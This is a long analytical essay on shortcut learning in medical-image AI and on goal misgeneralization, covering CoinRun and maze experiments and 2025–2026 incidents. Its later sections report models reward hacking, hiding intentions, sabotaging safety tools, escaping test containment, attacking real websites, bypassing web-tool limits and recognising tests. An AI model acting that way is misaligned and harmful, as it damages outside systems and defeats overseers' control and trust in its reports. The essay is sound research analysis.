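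A hospital could not avoid the problem just by training a model on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers only later discovered, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

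### COVID-19 detectors that used marks on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of people with COVID-19 were public. Researchers gathered what they could from journal articles and websites, and often took their negative examples from an older hospital collection. In those datasets, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a model could tell them apart by source instead of by signs of disease.

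DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a collection of this kind for their 2020 paper *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive X-rays from the web with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They assembled another from hospitals in one region of Spain, trained networks on each, and tested them on both. A later version of the study, in DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports AUCs of at least 0.99 on new images from the training collection, and of 0.76 and 0.70 on the other collection.

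The group expected the Spanish collection to be safer because its images came from a single region, but networks trained on it also failed elsewhere. Simpler models did no better. The gap also did not close when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. This change would have helped if the problem had been infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

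The researchers then used several methods to see what the networks relied on. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, sometimes picked out the lungs, but they also picked out image corners, arrows and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Another network learned to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. It clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

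A highlighted marker is only suggestive evidence that the model relied on it, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers between a positive X-ray and a negative one, the negative image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only about four in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. This example shows how strongly a marker could affect a prediction, but not how often markers decided the prediction across all the patients.

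*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the wider literature on COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. The team's search of papers from January to October 2020 found 2,212 records. They judged 415 relevant from the titles and abstracts, kept 319 after reading the full texts, and had 61 left after removing those with inadequate documentation. None of the models in those 61 papers was of potential clinical use.

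Some of the faults made shortcuts possible. Sixteen of the 61 papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays as a comparison group, often without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. A model trained on those children and on adults with COVID-19 could do well by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also described "Frankenstein datasets", assembled from other public datasets and released under new names. One group tested its model on a dataset it believed was external, but that dataset included the images used to train the model.

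The review's finding that no model was ready for use is well supported, but it is weaker evidence of how common shortcuts were. Roberts and colleagues rejected models for many reasons, including small samples and missing details, and did not test each one for a shortcut. They also warned that excluding a model for poor documentation was not a judgement on its quality.

### How much harm these failures did

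None of these studies recorded an injured patient. Gururangan and colleagues studied benchmarks, Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme with old X-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues trained their own versions of published designs. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals worry about liability. At least one design, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it on patients or only for research.

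In *Report 2957*, the AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the review by Roberts and colleagues as a separate incident. Anyone who counts the database's entries as accidents would therefore count a literature review as one.

DeGrave's dissertation describes a case closer to the clinic, in which a skin-cancer detector with European approval relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this by comparing the detector's answers before and after they applied the ink, so this failure too was found through a test rather than an accident. But a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that none occurred. If a detector misses a tumour, the patient and doctor may never learn that it made a mistake, or that ink was the cause.

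### Why these cases persuaded people

Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that image classifiers did much worse on datasets other than the one they were trained on, but few researchers changed their tests. The reasons the later cases had more effect are partly guesswork, because nobody seems to have measured them. The dates and details support some explanations and rule out others.

The higher stakes probably helped, though they were not essential. A missed pneumonia matters more to most people than a missed car, and by 2018 both companies and universities were rushing to build systems for reading scans, which Zech and colleagues gave as a reason for their study. Nobody's health depended on SNLI, yet within two years researchers were reporting scores for models given only the second sentence of each pair.

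Geirhos and colleagues published their account of "shortcut learning" in 2020, two years after the studies of language inference and pneumonia, so their unifying name came too late to explain the first cases. Gururangan and colleagues had already used the word "shortcuts" in passing. Geirhos and colleagues added the argument that covariate shift, dataset bias, the tank story and Clever Hans were versions of one problem. They also retold the pneumonia case alongside failures in language and object recognition. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* brought the same argument to a wider audience.

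The term "shortcut learning" spread. DeGrave and colleagues cited Geirhos and colleagues for it and put "shortcuts" in their title. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* treats "shortcut learning" as a standard term and calls it a major reason for the shortage of usable COVID-19 models. A common name makes a literature easier to search, but people who learned the name did not necessarily test their models differently.

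I think the most important difference was that later researchers could identify the cue a model relied on. The fall in accuracy that Torralba and Efros reported had several possible causes, and a colleague could reply that racing cars are different from family cars. It is harder to explain away a classifier that answers without seeing the first sentence, or a COVID-19 prediction that changes when somebody moves a marker on the X-ray. Saliency maps helped researchers find the cue in the X-rays, but in the language case they needed only a word count and a classifier given half the input.

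Retellings exaggerated this case, as they did the tank story. DeGrave and colleagues wrote that half of their model's predictive performance disappeared on outside images. That makes sense if you measure from 0.5, the score for guessing, since 0.76 is about halfway between 0.5 and 0.99. The Allen School's article says that accuracy fell by half, which sounds much worse. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* first says that the researchers audited hundreds of models, but later explains that these were variations they had made on a representative design.

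### New benchmarks and old differences

There are now many more papers about shortcuts and distribution shift, but that alone does not show that people who build ordinary models have changed how they test them.

The best-known new benchmark is WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2020. It has ten datasets, each with a shift that could arise in practice, such as a new hospital, a new camera location or a later year. Miller and colleagues used it in several of their comparisons, including the one on tumours. On that task, models trained in the ordinary way averaged 93.2% accuracy on images from the hospitals seen in training and 70.3% on images from a new one.

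WILDS brought back a public benchmark with a separate score for images from new sources, which the PASCAL contest had dropped in 2006, and made such a test much easier to run. But researchers choose their benchmarks, and those who choose WILDS are mostly interested in distribution shift already, so its popularity is better evidence of a new specialty than of a change in other researchers' habits.

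Datasets have changed less than one might hope. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the dataset-naming experiment with three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each. It correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples.

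Memorisation does not explain this result. When Liu and He split one collection at random into three fake datasets, a network could memorise which dataset each training image belonged to, but it scored only about 33% on new images, no better than guessing. Even a small network with only 7,000 parameters could tell the real datasets apart, identifying the correct dataset for 72.4% of the images.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argued that the network in this experiment was itself using a shortcut. The collections contain images of different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces of the original size. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the researchers resized real images in two steps to blur these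 traces, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

They then grouped images by content without using the dataset labels, relying on features from a network trained to ignore size and cropping. The groups matched the datasets 46.95% of the time. They called this near chance, which seems too strong when chance is 33.3%. A simple classifier trained on the same features with the dataset labels reached 66.9%, although those features may still have contained some information about image size. Image size explains a good part of Liu and He's result, but the datasets probably differ in content too.

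It matters more to a model's users whether training on one collection prepares it for another. The collections have no labels in common, so Liu and He could not compare how well models recognised cars, as Torralba and Efros had. They instead used a training task that needs no labels and measured the error on six collections. On each one, the network trained on that same collection did best, so larger collections had not removed the disadvantage of training on a different one. A network trained on a mixture, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average error.

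### Checklists and regulators

Medicine had rules for reporting prediction models before any of these failures. The TRIPOD checklist of 2015 included an item on how the patients used to validate a model differed from those used to develop it. Its 2024 successor, TRIPOD+AI, has 27 items and explicitly covers machine learning. Both are standards for reporting, so an author who tests a model at only one hospital can fully comply by saying so.

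Researchers also have to follow a checklist for it to help. Roberts and colleagues applied another checklist, CLAIM, published in 2020 for studies of AI in medical imaging, to 254 papers on deep learning for COVID-19. They excluded 215 for leaving out details the team considered essential, and 61% of the excluded papers did not adequately explain how the final model was chosen. The checklist was new and authors were in a hurry, so this does not show how well people follow such rules in ordinary times.

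Regulators have more power than a checklist because they can refuse to approve a product. In 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data, and data should represent the patients a device is meant for. But the principles are guidance, and they do not require testing at a fixed number of outside hospitals.

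Regulators were stricter than journals in at least one respect. A diagnostic model needs a cut-off score above which it classifies a patient as sick. Most of the COVID-19 papers did not state their cut-off, and Roberts and colleagues remarked that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would reject an application with that omission. But approval did not guarantee testing at more than one site. Eric Wu and colleagues read the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, and reported in 2021 that 93 of the summaries mentioned no multi-site evaluation. Some manufacturers may have done more testing than their summaries describe.

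### How often researchers test elsewhere

The share of studies that include external validation, medicine's name for a cross-dataset test, is a more direct measure of practice. Dong Wook Kim and colleagues examined 516 studies of AI for medical images published in 2018 and found that 6% had used it. In the COVID-19 review, 13 of the 61 papers (21%) reported external validation, and 47 tested only on data from the same source as their training data. One of the 13 came from the group that had unknowingly reused its training images.

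The samples are too different to show that the share rose from 6% to 21% in two years. Roberts and colleagues counted only papers on one disease that had passed a documentation check, and careful authors may be more likely both to document a model and to test it elsewhere. Even if the rise was real, about four in five of these papers still relied on the same-source test, though it was well known that hospitals differed. Neither count covers papers published after 2020, so they cannot show whether the failures of 2018 to 2021 changed the habit.

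Individual studies show what the missing tests might have found. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model for CT scans whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two groups of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first group and 0.67 on the second, which included patients from later in the pandemic. Both figures are far below the 0.99 that DeGrave and colleagues got by combining sources. The 0.76 may be closer to what such a model can do, though differences in the models and patients could also explain the gap.

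Who collects the data also seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether a single property, such as sharpness, is enough to separate positive X-rays from negative ones. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Four collections are too few to establish the cause, and the other three may contain shortcuts of a different kind. The result is consistent with what DeGrave's co-author Joseph Janizek told Physics World, that new network designs had made little difference in their study, whereas better data had "a very sizable impact".

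### Faults in testing outside medicine

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have tracked a wider set of testing errors known as data leakage. Leakage occurs when a test lets a model benefit from information it would not have in practice, which inflates its score. The simplest case is a test set that contains some of the training examples. Kapoor and Narayanan also include predictors that give away the answer, and test data that do not represent the population researchers want to draw conclusions about. This last kind overlaps with shortcuts.

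A 2023 survey reported that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By 2024 the survey's running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list is compiled from other researchers' reviews of their own fields, so it may have grown because more researchers are looking for leakage, not because more are committing it. The total also doesn't show how common leakage is, because nobody has checked most papers.

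Kapoor and Narayanan also reran published studies on predicting civil wars. Several had reported that complicated models clearly beat logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

### What an outside test can miss

A test at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as at those they were trained on. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that can tell men from women can do better than chance at both without learning anything about the disease.

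Their networks had also learned to use the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in partly the same way in both collections. So shortcuts probably raised even the reduced scores of 0.76 and 0.70. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That estimate is rough because they did not measure how much each cue contributed.

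Zech and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2018. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the X-rays labelled as showing the condition also show the tube. A model that looks for tubes could pass a test at almost any hospital, because doctors everywhere use them. It would miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and need the diagnosis most. The asthma rule in the Pittsburgh project also reflected the treatment patients had received.

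This part of the lesson has spread less widely. PSNet's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (June 2021), a notice on a US government patient-safety website, summarised the COVID-19 study for health workers. It recommended better training data, a better choice of prediction task and external validation before hospitals adopt a system. It omitted the study's warning that a model can perform well at an outside hospital and still be using a shortcut.

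## What the warnings about goal misgeneralization say and what supports them

If a chest X-ray model gives a wrong answer because it relies on a shortcut, a doctor may still overrule it. A system that takes actions could, because of a similar fault, competently carry out hundreds of steps towards something its developers never wanted. Researchers described this danger before anyone had demonstrated it, and the catastrophes they fear have not happened. Hindsight is therefore less likely to bias an assessment of these warnings than of the older ones, but nobody can yet check the predictions of catastrophe against what happens.

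### From argument to experiment

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem to informal writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in 2016. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analysed it at length for mesa-optimizers, their term for trained networks that themselves search through possible plans for those that best meet some objective. Training rewards only a network's behaviour, so a network with the wrong objective will do as well as one with the right objective if both behave the same way in training.

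One example from these warnings is a maze in which every door is red and the agent gets a reward for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward there. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes to a red object.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately ran no experiments. They expected the problem mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it then would require an artificial set-up. They wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. Only argument supported the warning until Langosco and colleagues released their experiments in 2021 and published them at ICML the next year.

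### Why training does not settle the goal

Shah and colleagues give an example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights by watching which ones Alice chooses. It scores each flight as

score = *a* × (price) + *b* × (number of stops) + *c* × (1 if it flies at night, otherwise 0)

and looks for weights that give Alice's choices the highest scores. Alice dislikes all three things, and stops most of all, so her real weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2, which treat high prices and night flights as attractions.

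| Flights on offer in training | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price 7, non-stop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights pick the same flight. If Alice can then choose between a non-stop day flight for 3 and a non-stop night flight for 9, the flights score −3 and −12 under her weights but 3 and 11 under the assistant's, so the assistant books the one she would like less. It still compares flights as well as before. In the training example, Alice could avoid a stop only by paying more or flying at night, so her choice did not show that she disliked either. One choice between two non-stop flights could have ruled out the assistant's weights.

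D'Amour and colleagues called the same situation in classifiers "underspecification". When several goals fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on chance and on which is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains the information that distinguishes it from the right one. In one game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned it points. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have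 this problem.

### The coin experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

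They published the failure rates as a graph without exact percentages. It shows that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and that more random placement reduced them further. It also shows that the original agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it did not ignore the coin entirely. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably hitting the coin by accident. Training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for their agent to find coins elsewhere.

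"Run to the end" was only a guess at what the agent had learned, so Langosco and colleagues tested it by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Agents of this type have one part that chooses moves and another that estimates future reward. The second part's estimates were highest just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the first and reaching the wall for the second.

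In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on which the developer wanted.

### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of a conversation in which a computer prompts the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3, then evaluates the expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher performed well with one unknown or three. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded with "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user had replied. Its instructions were to give the value once all the variables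 were known.

Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This is a looser example of goal misgeneralization than the coin, because Gopher was following examples in its prompt and no reward was involved. One could also say it copied the pattern of those examples too faithfully.

They were less sure about InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. If the raters had seen few harmful questions, "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" would have earned the same ratings, and the advice would be an example of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answers. In that case the reward itself was wrong, and the example shows reward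 misspecification.

Their most worrying example came from an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn in training by following an expert. When a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order took the expert's place, the agent followed that partner, even though it could observe its own negative rewards throughout. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

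### Whether "goal" is the right word

None of this shows that an agent has a goal by the standard of Hubinger and colleagues, who held that whether a system is optimizing for something depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and someone could describe it as pursuing that aim, but it does no searching or planning. A network that has only learned to press "right" and jump over things may be more like the bottle cap than like a planner.

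Langosco and colleagues said explicitly that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They proposed a statistical test instead. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and its path is more probable for something pursuing a reward than for something with a fixed set of reactions:

*p*(path, if it pursues some reward) > *p*(path, if it only reacts)

On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. It gave 0.07 for a memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved. But the researchers had generated these paths by rule to imitate the two kinds of failure, and they acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impossible as environments get larger.

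Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally. It covers Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector, which Shah and colleagues describe as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting the hospital. For a classifier, calling this a "goal" adds little to calling it a "shortcut".

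Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) read much more into the same experiments. Their paper, *Institutional AI*, calls the experiments the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", although the experimenters had inferred goals mainly from behaviour. It also says the sphere-visiting agent learned to follow a colour, whereas Shah and colleagues described the agent as imitating its partner.

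Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence between these positions. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent pairs of objects and fitted a preference score to each object, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

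The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs held back from the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. "Preference" is therefore a useful description of these agents, but a simple attraction to crosses could produce an equally consistent ranking without any planning.

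"It runs right" predicts the coin agent's behavior as well as any description of its goals. The choice between describing a habit and describing a goal matters more for the catastrophic scenarios. Shah and colleagues imagined a programming assistant that had learned to seek clicks on the "merge" button, which accepts its code, and that eventually stole money to bribe people to click it. A system with only a habit of writing acceptable code would never do this, because it would have to devise bribery as a new plan. They called their story quite implausible as written, but knew of no concrete technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

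### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

If a few levels can reveal the wrong goal, a training method could go looking for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, first showed why ordinary training may not make enough use of them. Let α be the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent with the wrong goal can lose points only in those levels, so

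average shortfall ≤ α

In practice, training stops slightly short of the best possible average, by some amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal may perform well enough that training doesn't eliminate it.

They proposed judging an agent by its regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the score the agent gets. An adversary chooses levels to make the regret as large as it can, and training tries to minimise the result:

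minimise over agents: the largest, over all mixes of levels, of (best possible score − agent's score)

The rarity of the levels that reveal the wrong goal no longer protects it, because the adversary can choose those levels every time. Group DRO similarly focuses on a classifier's worst group, but this method doesn't require anyone to label the groups. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of the best result on this measure is also within ε of the best score on any new mix of the same levels.

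They tested the idea in three small maze games with a mouse, varying the share of revealing levels in training.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share of revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

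These failures are clear cases of goal misgeneralization because the reward was correct and the mouse stayed competent. They also weaken the case for treating the 2% from CoinRun as a general rule. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. The most powerful version worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

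That version used a separate program to calculate the best possible score on each level, which is feasible only in simple games. The more realistic versions estimated it from the agent's own highest score on that level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely got a high score in the revealing levels, so this estimate was poor, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assumed that developers can create the revealing situations and reward the agent correctly in them. They acknowledged that rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual situations, which would replace goal misgeneralization with reward misspecification.

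### A proof about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralization more strictly. The agent must behave optimally for the training objective *U* in all training conditions, but in new conditions it must behave optimally for some other objective and do very badly on *U*. Few real systems behave optimally for any objective, so this definition suits proofs better than experiments.

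One warning about goal misgeneralization concerns a model that learns to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The model could learn to report the truth or to predict what the engineer will say. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, both policies receive perfect scores. They differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most want the model's help.

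Friedl and colleagues proved that a training method may produce the model that predicts the engineer if it evaluates models only by their behaviour and favours none of those that do equally well in training. They don't show how likely this outcome is, and they offer no solution. Unlike the method in the proof, real training does favour some models, since networks learn some rules more easily than others.

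They also considered an engineer whose mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. Every fully capable model will then learn to predict the engineer, because that gets more reward than telling the truth. This is reward misspecification, but the model's answers on the subtle bugs would look exactly the same as in the first case.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

The two faults are just as hard to tell apart in recent language models. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025 about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Anthropic's title attributes this to reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, so the case begins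 with reward misspecification. The spread from cheating to sabotage is a further, unintended generalization, but it does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization because the reward was not correct.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment, a related effect, alongside goal misgeneralization. When researchers train a language model further on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, it becomes misaligned on many other subjects. This is not clearly goal misgeneralization, because the researchers chose bad examples on purpose and so the training signal was not correct. Nor is it clearly reward misspecification, since developers did not misjudge what they were rewarding.

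*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but when they were given a record of a weaker agent drifting away from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. That record was the immediate cause of the drift, and the experiment does not trace the drift to a goal acquired in training, so this is not clearly a case of goal misgeneralization.

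The most serious cases happened outside a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that several Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the models to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a company's website in four runs.

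Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop the task altogether. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated does not fully explain the actions. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked.

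It is unclear whether these incidents show goal misgeneralization or reward misspecification. If every training exercise was harmless, "solve the exercise" and "solve it without hurting anyone" always earned the same reward, and the fault would be goal misgeneralization. It would be reward misspecification if training rewarded solutions even when the model ignored signs of harm. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the models encountered in training and how they were scored.

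The same difficulty applies to case studies from Anthropic in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a stand-in for a human. Anthropic counts only some of this behaviour as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions. Those cases are closer to the popular idea of a wrong goal than anything in CoinRun, but they do not show how the agents acquired their motivations.

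### What small games can establish

A sceptic can therefore fairly object that the clearest evidence still comes from small games, most of which researchers built to make agents fail. Shah and colleagues admitted that they designed many of their examples to show the fault, and that these examples therefore provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. Varying a small share of the training levels often fixed it, and large language models learn from far more varied material than an agent trained in mazes.

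Even among the game experiments, results differ on which stand-in an agent will learn. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines followed colour over shape. Brown and Young, who also used mazes and similar networks, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. If results do not carry over from one maze to another, they are a poor basis for predicting what a language model will do.

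However, variety helps only if it separates the right goal from the wrong one. The coin agent trained on 100,000 different levels, none of which separated the two. Nobody designed the sphere-visiting agent to fail, and the arithmetic of Alice's flights does not depend on the size of the model. These are good reasons to believe that goal misgeneralization can happen in large systems, but they provide no estimate of how often it will. Shah and colleagues suggested measuring that by changing features that stay fixed in training, counting how many changes expose a wrong goal, and checking how the count varies with scale.

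### How the warning compares with the older ones

Nobody needs hindsight to find the mechanism in these papers. What they recommend is less definite.

| Warning | Date | Described the mechanism? | Said what to do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger and colleagues | 2019 | Yes, in theory | Tentatively: restrict tasks, or select networks by their internal workings |
| Langosco and colleagues | 2021 | Yes, by experiment | Partly: vary the training environment |
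| Shah and colleagues | 2022 | Yes, by experiment | Partly: several approaches, none of them complete |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | 2025 | Yes, by proof and experiment | Yes, if developers can create and score the revealing situations |
| Friedl and colleagues | 2026 | Yes, by proof | No |

The warning describes its mechanism at least as clearly as Ponce and colleagues did for image classifiers in 2006, but it is harder to act on. A computer-vision researcher could follow their advice by testing a classifier on somebody else's photographs, without suspecting any particular cue. A developer testing an agent has to change something that never varied in training, and there are countless candidates. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met her friends in restaurants. It keeps booking restaurants after she asks for video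 calls, a failure few developers in 2019 would have thought to test for.

A language model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this recognition has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Monitoring an agent as it works is not yet a dependable substitute for testing. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses models that grade each step of another model's reasoning. These grading models can catch errors in steps that are easy to check individually, mostly in mathematics, but the survey found no evidence that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

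## How developers have responded, compared with the earlier record

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Researchers had warned for years that a capable system might pursue something its developers did not intend. The two companies' actions before and after the disclosures provide a rough check on whether such warnings are now taken more seriously than Torralba and Efros's was in 2011. The check is rough because nobody has established that goal misgeneralization caused the break-ins.

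### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure concerned Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target.

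This led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, it found that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. That incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

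Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Claude Mythos 5 had kept describing the internet as simulated, and in replays of the run it stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

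TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports another escape at OpenAI on September 20, in which an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

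### What the companies did beforehand

Both companies already had safety policies, which led to early action. thezvi's *Claude 4 You* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. But those safeguards were meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make weapons, and would not have corrected a wrong goal in the model.

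Tests for wrong goals began at about the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model included the company's first detailed alignment assessment, a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The following February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems the month before, but Anthropic did not yet know. Anthropic later found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise, so the attack does not refute the heading. But the company was reassuring readers while it lacked an important piece of evidence.

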